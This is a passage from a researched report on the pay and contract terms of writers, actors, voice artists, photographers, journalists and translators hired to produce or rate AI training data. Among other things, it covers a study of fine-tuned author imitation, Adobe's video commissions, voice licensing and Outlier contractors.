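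GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate version for each. They bought the e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage. Each fine-tuned version learned to produce the author's passage from its description. The published books supplied the training examples, so the researchers did not have to commission any. They excluded the passages used in the contest from the training data.

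The 28 writers served as expert readers, alongside 516 college-educated general readers, but never judged their own work. Readers saw the human and AI passages side by side without knowing which was which, and they also saw the original when judging style.

| Share of choices that went to the AI passage | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
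| Prompted models, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned model, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned model, writing quality | 58% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mainly report odds ratios, which look more dramatic. They divide the odds that a reader chose the AI passage by the odds that the reader chose the human one. If p is the AI's share of the choices, the result is

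odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

The ratio of 8.16 for style means that experts preferred the fine-tuned model in 74% of comparisons, and the ratio of 1.87 for quality means they preferred it in 58%. With the margin of error, the share for quality could be anywhere from about 52% to 63%. Fine-tuning clearly made the model better than the writers at imitating style, but its lead in quality among experts was modest.

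In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the reasons readers gave in an earlier round with 131 general readers. Experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and a character's inner life, while general readers rewarded text that flowed and was easy to follow. One general reader complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for them. But one expert also admitted in an interview that she had been "looking primarily for just readability".

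Experts also agreed with each other far more than general readers did. When judging the quality of the fine-tuned pairs, experts scored 0.67 and general readers 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Consistent judgements are easier to train on, which helps explain why the researchers paid experts $75 for ten quality comparisons and general readers about $15 an hour. But the general readers' disagreement may reflect real differences in taste, and general readers are more like book buyers than MFA students are.

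### What $81 buys

Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The researchers estimate that their writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, which makes the machine text 99.7% cheaper. Dhillon concluded in the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) that copying a writer's voice is "no longer rare or expensive".

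The $25,000 works out at 25 cents a word, or $75 for every 300 words, which is generous. At a more realistic eight cents a word, the rate science fiction magazines consider professional, the manuscript would cost $8,000, and the machine text would still cost only about 1% as much.

The AI cost in the comparison leaves out more. As Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge, it excludes the work of steering a model and editing its output into a coherent book. It also excludes the cost of writing the books the model learned from. The model did about as well for authors with few books as for those with many, and for Tony Tulathimutte the researchers had only two. They bought both as e-books, but commissioning two books of 50,000 to 80,000 words each at 25 cents a word would cost $25,000 to $40,000.

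Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia, and her co-authors argue that fine-tuning on an author's books to emulate them should not count as fair use. If courts agree, a company doing this would need the author's permission, and any fee the author charged would add to its costs.

The results suggest lower prices for short passages commissioned as training data in an established style. A developer has little reason to pay $75 for an imitation when a model trained on the author's own books imitates the style better. But because so little text is required, a developer could afford to pay well for a style not found in any available book. The developer would pay once and use the model indefinitely, so the initial fee would have to cover the full value of the writer's work.

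On this evidence, invention is harder to replace. Everyone in the contest, human or machine, worked from a detailed description of a scene that a celebrated author had already imagined. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty and colleagues compared prompts of about 30 words with much more detailed ones. With the short prompts, the models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6 out of 10, while the award-winning authors' passages scored 8.9. With the detailed prompts, the best models reached about 7.0, and MFA students given the same material reached 8.6. The scores came from the researchers' own scoring model. The language models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed since.

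The study's results are also a problem for vendors, who have to check that the text they buy was written by people. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, caught 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. A contractor could probably get machine text past such a check by spending about what one passage paid on fine-tuning a model.

### Short passages and borrowed voices

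A 450-word passage cannot show whether a writer can build a plot, develop a character or sustain a structure. The researchers reply that voice and style must work at this length before they can work at any other, and that novelists also write in pieces. That is reasonable, but a reader might like each of 250 such passages and still find the book monotonous or incoherent. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes similar success from fine-tuning much older models on single authors. Those models produced convincing dialogue and scenes, again over a page or two.

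The evidence from 2026 is broader but less controlled. In a later version of their paper, Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages. The AI text was preferred by 54%, close to the 57% preference for the prompted models among general readers judging quality, and well below the 70% for the fine-tuned model. The quiz-takers chose to participate, so they are not a representative sample of readers, and the quiz did not repeat the contest with newly hired writers. The researchers also cite a New Yorker essay in which accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing.

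Imitation is also an odd test of a writer's worth. MFA students spend years developing a voice of their own, and the contest asked them to suppress it. The experts slightly preferred a machine's imitations of authors such as Marilynne Robinson to the students' imitations, but they didn't compare the machine's work with stories the students had written in their own voices. Readers also didn't compare its quality with that of the original authors' writing because, as Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain, they might have recognised the originals or found them online.

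## Actors, artists and film-makers paid to make training data

Actors are harder to anonymise than writers. Friends, and often software, can recognise a face or voice in a recording, while few readers could guess who wrote a short story once the buyer had removed the writer's name. Some buyers pay for a particular performer's face or voice, for instance to give a voice assistant one actor's voice. Others only need examples of how people look, move and talk, and can easily replace one performer with another.

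### Actors recruited during the Hollywood strikes

From July to September 2023, Realeyes, a London company that measures how viewers react to advertisements, hired actors in Los Angeles for an "emotion study". Hollywood's screenwriters were already on strike, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, joined them in July, so many performers had no other work. The journalist Eileen Guo investigated the study for MIT Technology Review, and The Lowdown reprinted her article as *Actors Were Paid To Train AI As They Were Striking* (2023).

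Realeyes offered $150 an hour for at least two hours. Quartz described the set as a green-screen studio with three cameras. One participant, a 28-year-old whom Guo calls T, spent his session improvising from prompts, such as telling a sad story or playing a scene in which he was scared. He compared it to an acting workshop. His expressions, voice and movements would help train avatars for Meta and Realeyes's own emotion software.

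T thought the pay was very good. Guo compares it with a rate of roughly $200 a day in the union's contract, which is about what background actors earn. Two hours of the work therefore paid more than a day as an extra. Speaking roles pay much more, but a newcomer like T could rarely get them even before the strike.

Realeyes mentioned avatars in its posting, according to Quartz, but participants learned of Meta's involvement only when they arrived at the studio. T signed a data licence there after only skimming it. It is hard for an actor to study a contract or walk out over it after travelling to a shoot where a crew is waiting.

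The licence made Realeyes the sole owner of the recordings, with irrevocable rights to license and modify them, including in formats that might not exist yet. Meta could create a template of a performer's face or voice to identify that person. It could also pass the data to outside researchers beyond its control, and make derivative works from it forever. In return, Meta promised not to develop models that generated the performer's specific face or voice in its products. Realeyes had promised in its posting not to use anyone's "individual likeness" commercially.

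Both promises protect an actor against a recognisable copy, but they do not stop a developer from teaching a model how a frightened face moves and applying those movements to an invented face. Jessica, a background actor in New York, told Guo that a company could scan a few Asian performers, build an "Asian avatar" and use it instead of hiring one of them. It would be hard for the performers to sue because they wouldn't recognise themselves in the composite. Emily Poler, a litigator, questioned whether a person can knowingly waive rights over things that don't exist yet.

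Max Kalehoff, a vice president at Realeyes, saw no contradiction between the company's promises and its contracts. He said that if a client wanted to use the images commercially, Realeyes would insist on full consent and fair pay. But the licence already gave Meta broad rights, which it could use without Realeyes's agreement. Meta did not answer Guo's questions.

Realeyes told applicants that the job did not count as struck work. This was formally plausible, since the union was striking against film and television studios and T was not a member. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, had called the dispute over AI "existential" that summer, but he was speaking about entertainment in general. A union contract with the studios would not bind technology companies running research projects.

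Some actors saw the study as a way to get around the strike. Jessica wondered whether the companies wanted their images before the union could set rules. Kalehoff called the timing an unfortunate coincidence, and the dates alone can't disprove this. T accepted that his work might one day help replace actors, but thought the companies would find "a sneakier way" without asking permission if he refused.

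### Adobe's video commissions

In 2024 Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, was building a video generator. It offered photographers and artists in its network $120 for a set of more than 100 clips, according to The Star's *Adobe is buying videos for RM13 per minute to build AI model* (2024), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Adobe calls such a commission a "mission".

Adobe asked for 100 to 150 silent clips of one person, each 10 to 30 seconds long, in its brief *Video of a Person in Motion*, which closely matches Bloomberg's description of the job. The set had to include movements such as running and dancing, emotions from joy to disgust, close-ups of hands, feet and other body parts, and the handling of everyday objects. A contributor could earn up to $1,200 by submitting up to ten sets, each with a different person.

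Adobe paid $120 a set, or between 80 cents and $1.20 a clip. The shortest acceptable set contained less than 17 minutes of footage and the longest contained 75, so contributors earned between $1.60 and $7.20 a minute, and sending more footage lowered the rate. Bloomberg put the average at $2.62 per minute and the maximum at about $7.25. For a later mission on people preparing food, Adobe recommended clips of 15 to 40 seconds and preferred longer ones, but again paid by the set.

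Adobe rejected sets that were too repetitive, a rule that follows from how video generators usually learn. Engineers add random noise to the frames of each clip, and the model learns to remove it using a description of the clip. A second clip of the same man waving in the same kitchen adds little to this training, so contributors had to keep changing the action, angle or clothing, which takes longer than filming continuously.

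Suppose a photographer films 120 clips for $120. She spends an hour planning, arranging the legal release and taping over logos, and another hour sorting and uploading. Everything else depends on how long each clip takes, including directions, retakes and moving the camera:

hourly pay = $120 / (2 hours + 120 × minutes per clip / 60)

The person being filmed is also working, so the last column of the table divides the fee by both people's hours.

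| Time per clip | Photographer's hours | Pay per hour if she keeps the whole fee | Pay per hour if they share it by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4 | $30 | $20 |
| 2 minutes | 6 | $20 | $12 |
| 4 minutes | 10 | $12 | $6.67 |

These figures assume that she already owns the equipment, pays nothing for the location, and gets the set accepted. Adobe warned that it would reject the entire set without pay if a clip contained trademarks or had similar problems, so one overlooked logo could leave her unpaid for six hours' work.

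A photographer on Adobe's forum, in the thread *About missions* (2026), reported completing 43 photo missions in about eight months, with only three rejected. At that rejection rate, the $20 in the middle row would average $18.60. A beginner who had one set in three rejected would average $13.33.

### Photographs, drawings and music

Adobe paid far less for single photographs. The Star reports a price of 6 to 16 cents an image for subjects such as bananas and flags. To earn $20 an hour, a photographer would need 125 accepted pictures an hour at 16 cents each, or about 333 at 6 cents. Adobe also rejects near-identical photographs, which makes it harder to reach those numbers by photographing the same objects repeatedly.

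Photographers cannot count on regular missions either. Adobe invites selected contributors and gives each mission a fixed number of slots, and a rejected submission still uses one. The photographer with 43 missions had noticed fewer invitations in recent months. A forum volunteer guessed that Adobe might not need AI training material at the time.

In an earlier set of answers for contributors, Adobe said it could not specify how it would use their material in AI training, and advised photographers and models who were uncomfortable with this not to take part. The later version drops this warning and recommends that photographers confirm expectations with models beforehand. Photographers can hardly do that if Adobe hasn't told them how it will use the material.

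Adobe's terms in force from April 2026 are similarly one-sided. Adobe makes one final payment, keeps the details of its requests confidential and does not let contributors withdraw accepted work unless they have a technical or legal need to. In July Adobe added a clause for requests that are expressly for exclusive work. Under this clause, Adobe takes a perpetual, irrevocable licence, and photographers may not use their own pictures for any purpose without written permission. The people who sold clips in 2024 may have agreed to different terms.

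The person on camera has even less say. Adobe deals with the photographer and requires a signed release from the model, but its motion brief sets no fee for the model. Adobe also told contributors to put the model's name and age in the title of each set. The release shows that the model agreed to commercial use, but a friend who signed one for an afternoon's filming may not have expected the footage to train a video generator.

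There is much less evidence about newly commissioned drawing, design and music. Surge AI advertises platinum recording artists, but this does not show what those musicians make for it or what they earn. A developer could also hire an illustrator to rank generated images or a composer to rank melodies. It is unclear how common such jobs are or how well they pay. Separately from its commissions, Adobe pays a bonus to contributors whose existing stock it considered for training.

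### Improvisers and conversation partners

Scripted clips of single emotions leave out much of ordinary conversation, such as interruptions, hesitations and changes of subject. In February 2026 Handshake, a job-search platform that had moved into AI training, sought performers who could supply what was missing. Its posting *Improv Actor* (2026) offered to match performers with one another over video and give them a light prompt to explore. Handshake also supplied personality notes and creative constraints, and wanted performers to keep a character's voice and emotional logic consistent across scenes.

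Field reported in *AI companies want to harvest improv actors’ skills to train AI* that pay averaged $74 an hour. This was about half of what Realeyes paid, but performers could work from home and fit sessions around auditions. Field warned that pay on such projects often drops soon after people sign up, and that workers compete for tasks that can disappear at any moment.

Handshake said only that it was working with "one of the leading AI companies". It did not name the developer or the purpose, and it declined to comment. Semafor linked the hiring to the growth of voice chat, in which a flat or misplaced tone is more obvious than in text. On Reddit, one improviser was sure that the recordings would train video generators, while another thought they were for human conversation and had planned to sabotage them. Both guesses could be correct, because video calls capture faces as well as voices.

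Babel Audio, another data vendor, pays people to record conversations and doesn't ask for stage experience. Its posting *AI Trainer English Dialogue & Speech* offers $17.50 per recorded hour, plus performance-based extras, for unscripted 15-minute talks on a topic the two participants choose. Each talk earns $4.38 before extras. If finding a partner and settling on a topic took five unpaid minutes per talk, a participant could complete three talks an hour and earn $13.13. In another posting, the company asks for "emotionally rich" five-minute video conversations that should feel like meeting someone new.

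Handshake's average pay is more than four times Babel Audio's rate, although both jobs consist of strangers talking without a script. The higher pay is probably for an actor's ability to sound hurt or delighted when a developer needs another example, which an ordinary participant may do only by chance.

Acting skill does not explain all the rates, however. OpenTrain, a marketplace for AI training jobs, advertised $30 an hour for scripted voice recording. Another of its postings offered $20 to $50 to voice actors with their own recording equipment. Casting Networks' *Voice-Over Actor* offered $400, plus the agent's fee, for four hours in New York making recordings to be used only in AI training. Casting Callback's *In Person Voice-Over Paid Casting Call* offered $1,300 for a four-hour session in southern California in May 2026.

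The Californian job mainly required participants to be American-born, preferably with a regional accent. They also had to sign a data release. They would answer questions and perform some light dialogue. The buyer had to find Bostonians and Texans within reach of one studio during a single month, which may explain the price better than the difficulty of the performance does.

The Recording Club, a small Los Angeles studio, pays performers $30 an hour for their time and a licence fee for the rights once the recordings are complete. The total is typically about $6,510 for fifty recorded hours. Even if each recorded hour took two hours in the studio, wages would come to $3,000 and the licence fee to $3,510. The studio also pays for a 90-minute trial session whether or not it chooses the performer, and will pay for a lawyer to read the contract for applicants. These are the studio's own advertised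 terms, but they show that a buyer can pay for selection time, which vendors often leave unpaid.

### What a recognisable voice costs

Pay is much higher when a buyer wants one person's voice for a product. 404 Media's *Voiceover Artists Weigh the 'Faustian Bargain' of Lending Their Talents to AI* describes a job listing that offered up to $80,000 for 19 hours of work, or about $4,200 an hour. By comparison, a national advertising campaign for a big brand might pay $6,000. In April 2026 Casting Networks' *Voice Project* advertised $40,000 plus 20% for the voice of an assistant in a range of home speakers, and said that performers who agreed to let their voice be used in perpetuity would probably get preference.

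These fees cover much more than studio time. Customers might hear the voice at home every day for years, and the company can make it speak any sentence without calling the performer back. Rival brands may also avoid a voice that listeners already associate with one product. A $40,000 fee could turn out to be low compared with the cost of all the future sessions it replaces.

Many of these employers prefer to work outside union agreements. OpenAI asked for non-union actors when it cast ChatGPT's voices in 2023, according to The Spokesman-Review's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*. The home-speaker and Californian jobs were also non-union. Without a union agreement, performers or their agents have to negotiate limits on reuse themselves.

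A performer can take a share of what a voice earns instead of selling it outright. *A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice* (Royle, 2026) profiles Victoria Lynn Carroll, who spent about a day recording for each of two AI clones. She had to talk naturally for hours, because any "um" would turn up in the model. She now gets a commission whenever someone uses an app with her voice, and makes more than $4,500 a month.

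At that rate, Carroll would need about 18 months to earn $80,000. After that, she would be ahead of someone who had taken the large flat fee, if customers kept choosing her voice and the company stayed in business. She had ten years' full-time experience, and Royle warns that ordinary people should expect to earn much less. Carroll said the clones had made up for voice work she was losing to AI.

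After the Realeyes study, the film-making site No Film School argued that actors, too, should be paid each time a company uses their recorded data, much as they receive residuals when a programme is shown again. This is practical for a clone, because software can count how often users select it. It is much harder for an avatar model trained on hundreds of faces, since no one can tell whose performance produced a particular smile. A developer could still set aside part of its revenue and divide it among performers according to minutes recorded, but they would have to trust the developer's accounts.

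One-off payment remains common. BriefGlance's *Voices of Concern* (2026) reports that the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) surveyed more than 1,000 voice professionals. Nearly a third had received requests to license their voices for AI, often for a single fee. In addition, 21% said they had lost work to AI in the past year, up from 14% a year earlier.

Some of those who lose work blame their colleagues. Fortune (2023) reports that Alejandro Graue, an Argentine voice actor, found that a YouTube channel had replaced him with a cheaper AI voice. He was angry at the performers who lend their voices to such tools and who, he said, would "eventually render all of us obsolete". One of those performers described very long sessions recording words and individual letters in different styles. Carroll had the same fear as Graue, but reasoned that AI voices already existed and she might as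 well take the money.

### Consent over a face or voice

Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) interviewed 20 professional voice actors for *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*. One had recorded the original male voice of a large technology company's assistant for a session fee and a yearly payment not to work with competitors. His contract allowed use in any technology "now known or unknown, in perpetuity". His daughter and a friend later told him that other companies were using his voice, and people asked whether he had made a hotel advertisement in Berlin. He renegotiated, but because of the original deal he still earned far less than the woman who voiced the assistant's female version, who reportedly earned around $250,000 a year.

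Another actor said that performers had signed away "the right to the performance and not the voice print". A voiceprint is the pattern that lets software identify a speaker. Changing accent or playing a character does not fully hide it, and the researchers warn that even supposedly anonymous recordings may be traced to a person. A novelist whose style a model copies may lose sales, but a voice actor whose voice is copied may also have to convince a bank or a relative that a call came from an impostor.

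Actors can give away a usable voice sample in an audition, before they sign a contract. Sharma and colleagues list five actors who heard their audition recordings in released work. Interviewees regarded unusually long audition requests as a warning sign. Some inserted beeps into their samples to make them useless for cloning, but most feared they would lose the job if they did this. The study included too few people to show how often such misuse happens, and several actors only suspected it because they could not track a file after sending it.

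Clients can also use a recording for more than the performer agreed to. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) reports that Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voice actor, alleges that the train company ScotRail used an AI version of her voice for announcements without her proper consent. Other performers in the same research said that clients had cloned them to make small corrections, for which the clients would once have paid them to return.

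Copyright offers performers limited help because in the United States it generally protects a particular recording but not the voice itself. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before collecting identifiers such as voiceprints. OECD's *Tech Giants Sued for Using Voiceprints to Train AI Without Consent* (2026) records that journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued Google, Meta, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia under this law. The parties are likely to dispute whether training a speech model involves collecting voiceprints if its makers never try to identify the speakers.

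If a performer regrets selling recordings, the chance of having them removed depends on what the buyer made. A company can remove a cloned voice from its menu, because users choose it as a separate option. Removing one actor from a general speech or avatar model would usually mean retraining it without those recordings, and copies of the older version might already be in use elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to trace or retract a voice once it has spread through models and platforms.

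Some contracts are meant to preserve performers' control by requiring their consent before each use. The Logic, a Canadian news site, reports that performers on the casting platform Voices.com set the rates for their own clones and manage contracts as they would for ordinary jobs. NAVA's *fAIr Voices* describes an agreement with the developer Ethovox under which the performer approves every customer and project. Ethovox pays $563 for the first hour of recording and $148 for each further half-hour, or $1,451 for a four-hour session. That is slightly more than the Californian buyer paid and over three times the New York fee. The performer can end the agreement, but customers who already hold an approved licence may keep using the voice.

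## Journalists and literary translators on Outlier

Outlier, a platform that Scale AI opened in 2023, had more than 900,000 freelancers by October 2026, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, an announcement by the European privacy group noyb. Scale AI advertises specifically for journalists and professional translators, but the advertised tasks involve neither reporting nor translating.

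### Recruitment through a university portal

In December 2024 an Outlier recruiter wrote to Carla McCanna through Handshake, which her university used as its careers portal. McCanna had finished a master's degree in journalism at Northwestern University that August and was looking for a staff job. She had never heard of Outlier or done any data work, but the recruiter told her that her skills fitted a "writing expert role".

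Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes how McCanna and several others came to the work. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in Glendale, California, found a posting on LinkedIn in spring 2024. Cory Clark, who had been a local reporter and photojournalist in Philadelphia for over a decade, heard about Outlier from a colleague. Clark later recommended it to other journalists, and McCanna told classmates about it when they asked what she was doing. Outlier could find applicants easily because the American news industry had cut nearly 5,000 jobs in 2024, 59% more than the year before.

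The advertisements used titles such as "AI writing evaluator", "freelance writer" and "fact checker". Scale AI told Nieman Lab that it was changing "fact checker" to "AI trainer" to make clear that the job was not content moderation. The new title avoids that misunderstanding but is less specific about the work.

Scale AI's spokesperson said that journalists "make great general contributors" because they write well and understand texts, and that remote, flexible work tends to suit them. English-speaking journalists tended to qualify for generalist postings, while specialists in other subjects could earn much more. In listings on a University of Miami careers site, Outlier offered up to $30 an hour for technical writing, $45 to $60 for mathematics and $60 for nuclear physics.

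### Rating and checking real chats

Partika usually worked in 30-minute blocks. She read real, anonymised conversations between users and products such as Meta AI or ChatGPT, and rated the model's responses against a rubric. If a user had asked for a cover letter based on a job description, she checked whether the letter included the experience the job called for, made grammatical sense and had the right tone.

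In other conversations, Partika had to check facts. When a user asked about Hamlet's soliloquy, she had to confirm that the answer discussed the right speech and that its interpretation matched current thinking. She also looked up claims about science and mathematics. All the Outlier contractors who spoke to Nieman Lab did a lot of fact-checking, which included marking invented facts and answers drawn from unreliable websites. Many compared it to spot-checking an article, where an editor verifies the names, figures and main claims but not every sentence.

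Clark said the work used his research skills, his knowledge of history and politics, and his command of English, but didn't require him to interview anybody. Interviewing is a large part of reporting. A contractor can compare an answer with what others have published, but cannot phone a witness or find out something that nobody has written down.

Some postings do ask for original writing. One of Outlier's Miami listings describes an "AI coach" who assesses machine-written text, reviews other contractors' work and writes original responses as examples of excellent writing for the model. Outlier also advertised on the job board of Bond University in Australia for journalists who write Korean. The sample tasks were the same three as in 2023, which included the short story but no journalism.

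The balance may also have shifted since then. One version of Outlier's *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*, a recruitment page online in spring 2026, lists copywriters, journalists and editors as suitable applicants and still includes the short story, after three tasks of assessing, ranking and giving feedback. In another version, which drops the story, Outlier asks writers to adopt a "user mindset" and write the requests they would really make of a chatbot, then use rubrics and rank the model's responses, so the contractors' own writing consists mostly of prompts.

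Real conversations also expose contractors to whatever users type. Partika said the content was "quite often" explicit or sensitive. Outlier asked her to flag such chats rather than rate them, so she still had to read them but didn't have to analyze them in detail. In January 2025 other Outlier workers sued Scale AI over psychological harm.

Users also have reason for concern. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reported from leaked documents and real prompts that people were still reading ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of the conversations contained sensitive personal information. Removing a user's name offers limited protection if they have pasted in their full employment history to get a cover letter.

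Outlier's supply of chats depends on which developers do business with its owner, Scale AI. After Meta bought a stake in Scale AI in June 2025, OpenAI began winding down its work with the company and Google reportedly planned to leave, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startups Meta deal* (2025). Both still appear on noyb's October 2026 list of Scale AI's best-known customers, though the list may mix past and present clients. A freelancer who relies on one developer's projects can lose them because of a deal like Meta's.

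### What the advertised rates come to

McCanna earned about $35 an hour and worked close to full time for her first couple of months. Partika made $17 to $20 an hour on most projects and called the income "incredibly helpful". Clark had stopped seeking new freelance assignments to work for Outlier, but in summer 2024 he struggled to find projects there and had to take another part-time job.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* provides evidence on unpaid time. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, contacted over 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed more than 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors. One of them, John, was about to start a PhD in literature in Brighton, England. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work at $15 an hour and 12 hours of unpaid training:

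($15 × 36) / (36 + 12) = $11.25 an hour

Some of that training was for projects that never started. The $15 rate was only a few cents above the British minimum wage at the time, so even much less unpaid work would have brought his pay below it.

| Contractor or advertisement | Pay per hour | Time counted |
|---|---|---|
| McCanna, US | about $35 | paid hours |
| Partika, US | $17–$20 on most projects | paid hours |
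| John, UK | $15 | paid hours |
| John, UK | $11.25 | paid hours and training |
| Worker in Germany | $7 | all work, worker's estimate |
| Another US worker | under $5 | all work, worker's estimate |
| Language worker in Portugal | about $4 | all work, worker's estimate |
| Outlier, page for US writers | $25 on average | main project work |
| Outlier, page for five English-speaking countries | $12.50–$34.50 | main project work |

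The five-country page advertises "up to $35" at the top and gives the full range further down. McCanna was therefore earning the most that Outlier now advertises for such work, while Partika was earning less than the advertised American average. The pages are more than a year newer than the interviews, so the comparison is approximate. According to both pages, rates may be lower for onboarding and overtime.

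The lowest estimates in the table need some caution. If the American who estimated less than $5 an hour had received the advertised average of $25, she would have worked more than four unpaid hours for every paid one. That is possible for someone who did a lot of training and then got few tasks. More likely, her paid rate was lower, or she also lost money on tasks she didn't finish in time.

Some training is paid. One of Outlier's Miami listings, for experts in the English language, offers a paid "Enablement Program" that teaches people how to train models. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions about pay. Outlier's general manager, Xiaote Zhu, has said that tens of thousands of contributors earned hundreds of millions of dollars on the platform in a year.

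A typical Outlier week of 5 to 10 hours at $25 an hour pays $125 to $250 before tax, which is a useful supplement but not enough to live on. Even in one of Outlier's own testimonials, an Italian language specialist who praises the platform for giving him more than 30 hours of stable work a week says he lives with his family and pays no rent.

### Timers and empty queues

According to Carrer's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), Outlier releases tasks in batches that many contractors can see at once, and a contractor has to click on a task before somebody else does. Contractors don't know when the next batch will come, and they aren't paid for the time they spend watching for it. A language worker in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that an email announcing new tasks might arrive at one in the morning, and that the tasks were gone when she woke up.

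The article draws on a study by DiPLab, a research group that examines the labour behind AI, and Reversing.Works, a collective that does technical investigations for trade unions. The two groups interviewed 35 Outlier workers in Europe, most of them graduates. The workers earned an average of about €1,200 a month, 30% below the cost of living. Recruitment campaigns had promised up to $30 or $40 an hour.

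The interviewees said that tasks usually had to be finished in about 20 minutes and that anyone who took longer got half pay. How much a slow contractor loses depends on how the vendor applies that rule. At $30 an hour, a 20-minute task earns $10. If a contractor needs half an hour and the vendor halves the rate only for the extra ten minutes, she gets $12.50, or $25 an hour. If it halves the payment for the whole task, she gets $5, or $10 an hour. AlgorithmWatch found that on some projects a contractor who also runs out of overtime gets nothing. A teacher with a doctorate spent two hours reworking a document, failed to locate the second of two errors the system had flagged, and stood to earn nothing for the task.

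Time limits discourage careful fact-checking. A contractor can submit her rating once she finds one source that supports a claim, and if she looks for a second she risks losing part of her pay and missing the next task. Clara, a former Outlier worker who spoke to Carrer under a false name, said she finished each task as fast as she could because others would take the work if she didn't. She had joined as an unemployed student in the middle of moving house, and she stayed for two years.

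Outlier also monitors its contractors closely. The DiPLab study identified 16 programs that record biometric data, social media activity or behaviour on the platform. Based on this research, noyb filed five complaints with data protection authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria in October 2026. Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). Regulators had not found any wrongdoing by early November.

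### Four journalists with other employers

In June 2026 the Reuters Institute, a centre for journalism research at Oxford, published *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a set of interviews with four freelance journalists who had trained AI elsewhere. Two earned more from AI training than from journalism, and two earned less.

| Journalist | Employer or client | Terms | Pay compared with journalism |
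|---|---|---|---|
| Darius Osborne, US | Meta | salaried job | better |
| Khaleda Khan, Canada | xAI | salaried, for six months | better |
| Bettina Blass, Germany | tisix.io, a start-up | hourly | usually worse |
| Bisma Farooq, India | Invisible Technologies, a data vendor | per task | usually worse |

A salaried analyst still gets paid on a day when the employer runs short of videos to label, whereas Farooq earned money only for completed tasks and had to compete with others for them. She found the competition exhausting and stopped doing tasks, although she is still registered. But a salary offers no lasting security if the contract is short. Khan learned after six months that xAI would not renew hers.

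The terms may not explain the whole difference. Osborne and Khan had recently graduated and could not find staff jobs, so they were comparing a technology company's salary with occasional freelance fees. Blass had been freelancing since 2003 and Farooq for five years, and both presumably had editors who paid them established rates. Meta and xAI can also afford to pay more than a German start-up. Four people are too few to separate these causes.

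The interviews show that using journalistic skill did not bring higher pay. Osborne labelled AI-generated videos according to whether they met quality standards, and felt he was not using journalism skills at all. Blass wrote the rules that taught an editing tool to turn press releases and police alerts into news articles that begin with the most important fact, as reporters learn to do. Her work required knowledge of journalism but paid less than her articles.

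Outlier's journalists share conditions with workers in both poorly paid arrangements. Like Blass, they get an hourly rate rather than a salary, and like Farooq, they may find no tasks available. McCanna's $35 an hour made up for this while projects lasted. Partika's rates left less to save for a summer like Clark's.

### Turkish literary translators

In early 2025, Rest of World, which had broken the story of the hired poets, reported on Turkish translators under a headline that described them as training the tools that would replace them. Scapin (2025) recommended the report on a blog for teachers and listed the possible consequences as replacement by language models, weaker skills, and fewer careers for all but elite scholars.

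Outlier's advertisements help explain why translators accepted the work. Scale AI offered Turkish writers less than $5 an hour in 2023. By April 2024, its Outlier posting *AI Training for Turkish Writers* offered $17.50 to $20 for the same kind of work. Turkish wages cannot have risen nearly as fast, so the increase probably reflects a client's need for Turkish text or a shortage of good applicants at the old rate.

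The average pay advertised in Outlier's *Turkish Freelance Writer* fell from $20 an hour around the turn of 2025 to $15 in a later version, which Outlier withdrew in July 2025. Location may explain some of the fall, since the earlier version covered eight locations whereas the later one was for people in Turkey. The tasks and preferred qualifications were the same in both versions.

Experience as a professional translator comes first on the list of desirable expertise, but all three sample tasks are entirely in Turkish: ranking a model's responses, writing a short story, and assessing whether a text is accurate. Literary translators are well suited to ranking responses because they constantly compare versions of a sentence. Writing a short story requires them to invent one, which translating a novel does not. Their knowledge of a foreign language may matter mainly for reading instructions.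 A competing advertisement from Invisible Technologies, listed on Working Nomads as *Turkish Advanced AI Data Trainer*, states that training is in Turkish but internal meetings are in English.

Invisible Technologies offered starting pay of $10 to $11 an hour, well below Outlier's average, but with a commitment of 20 or 40 hours a week. A 40-hour week at $10 an hour would pay $400. Earning that at Outlier's later average of $15 would take nearly 27 paid hours, and Outlier did not guarantee any hours.

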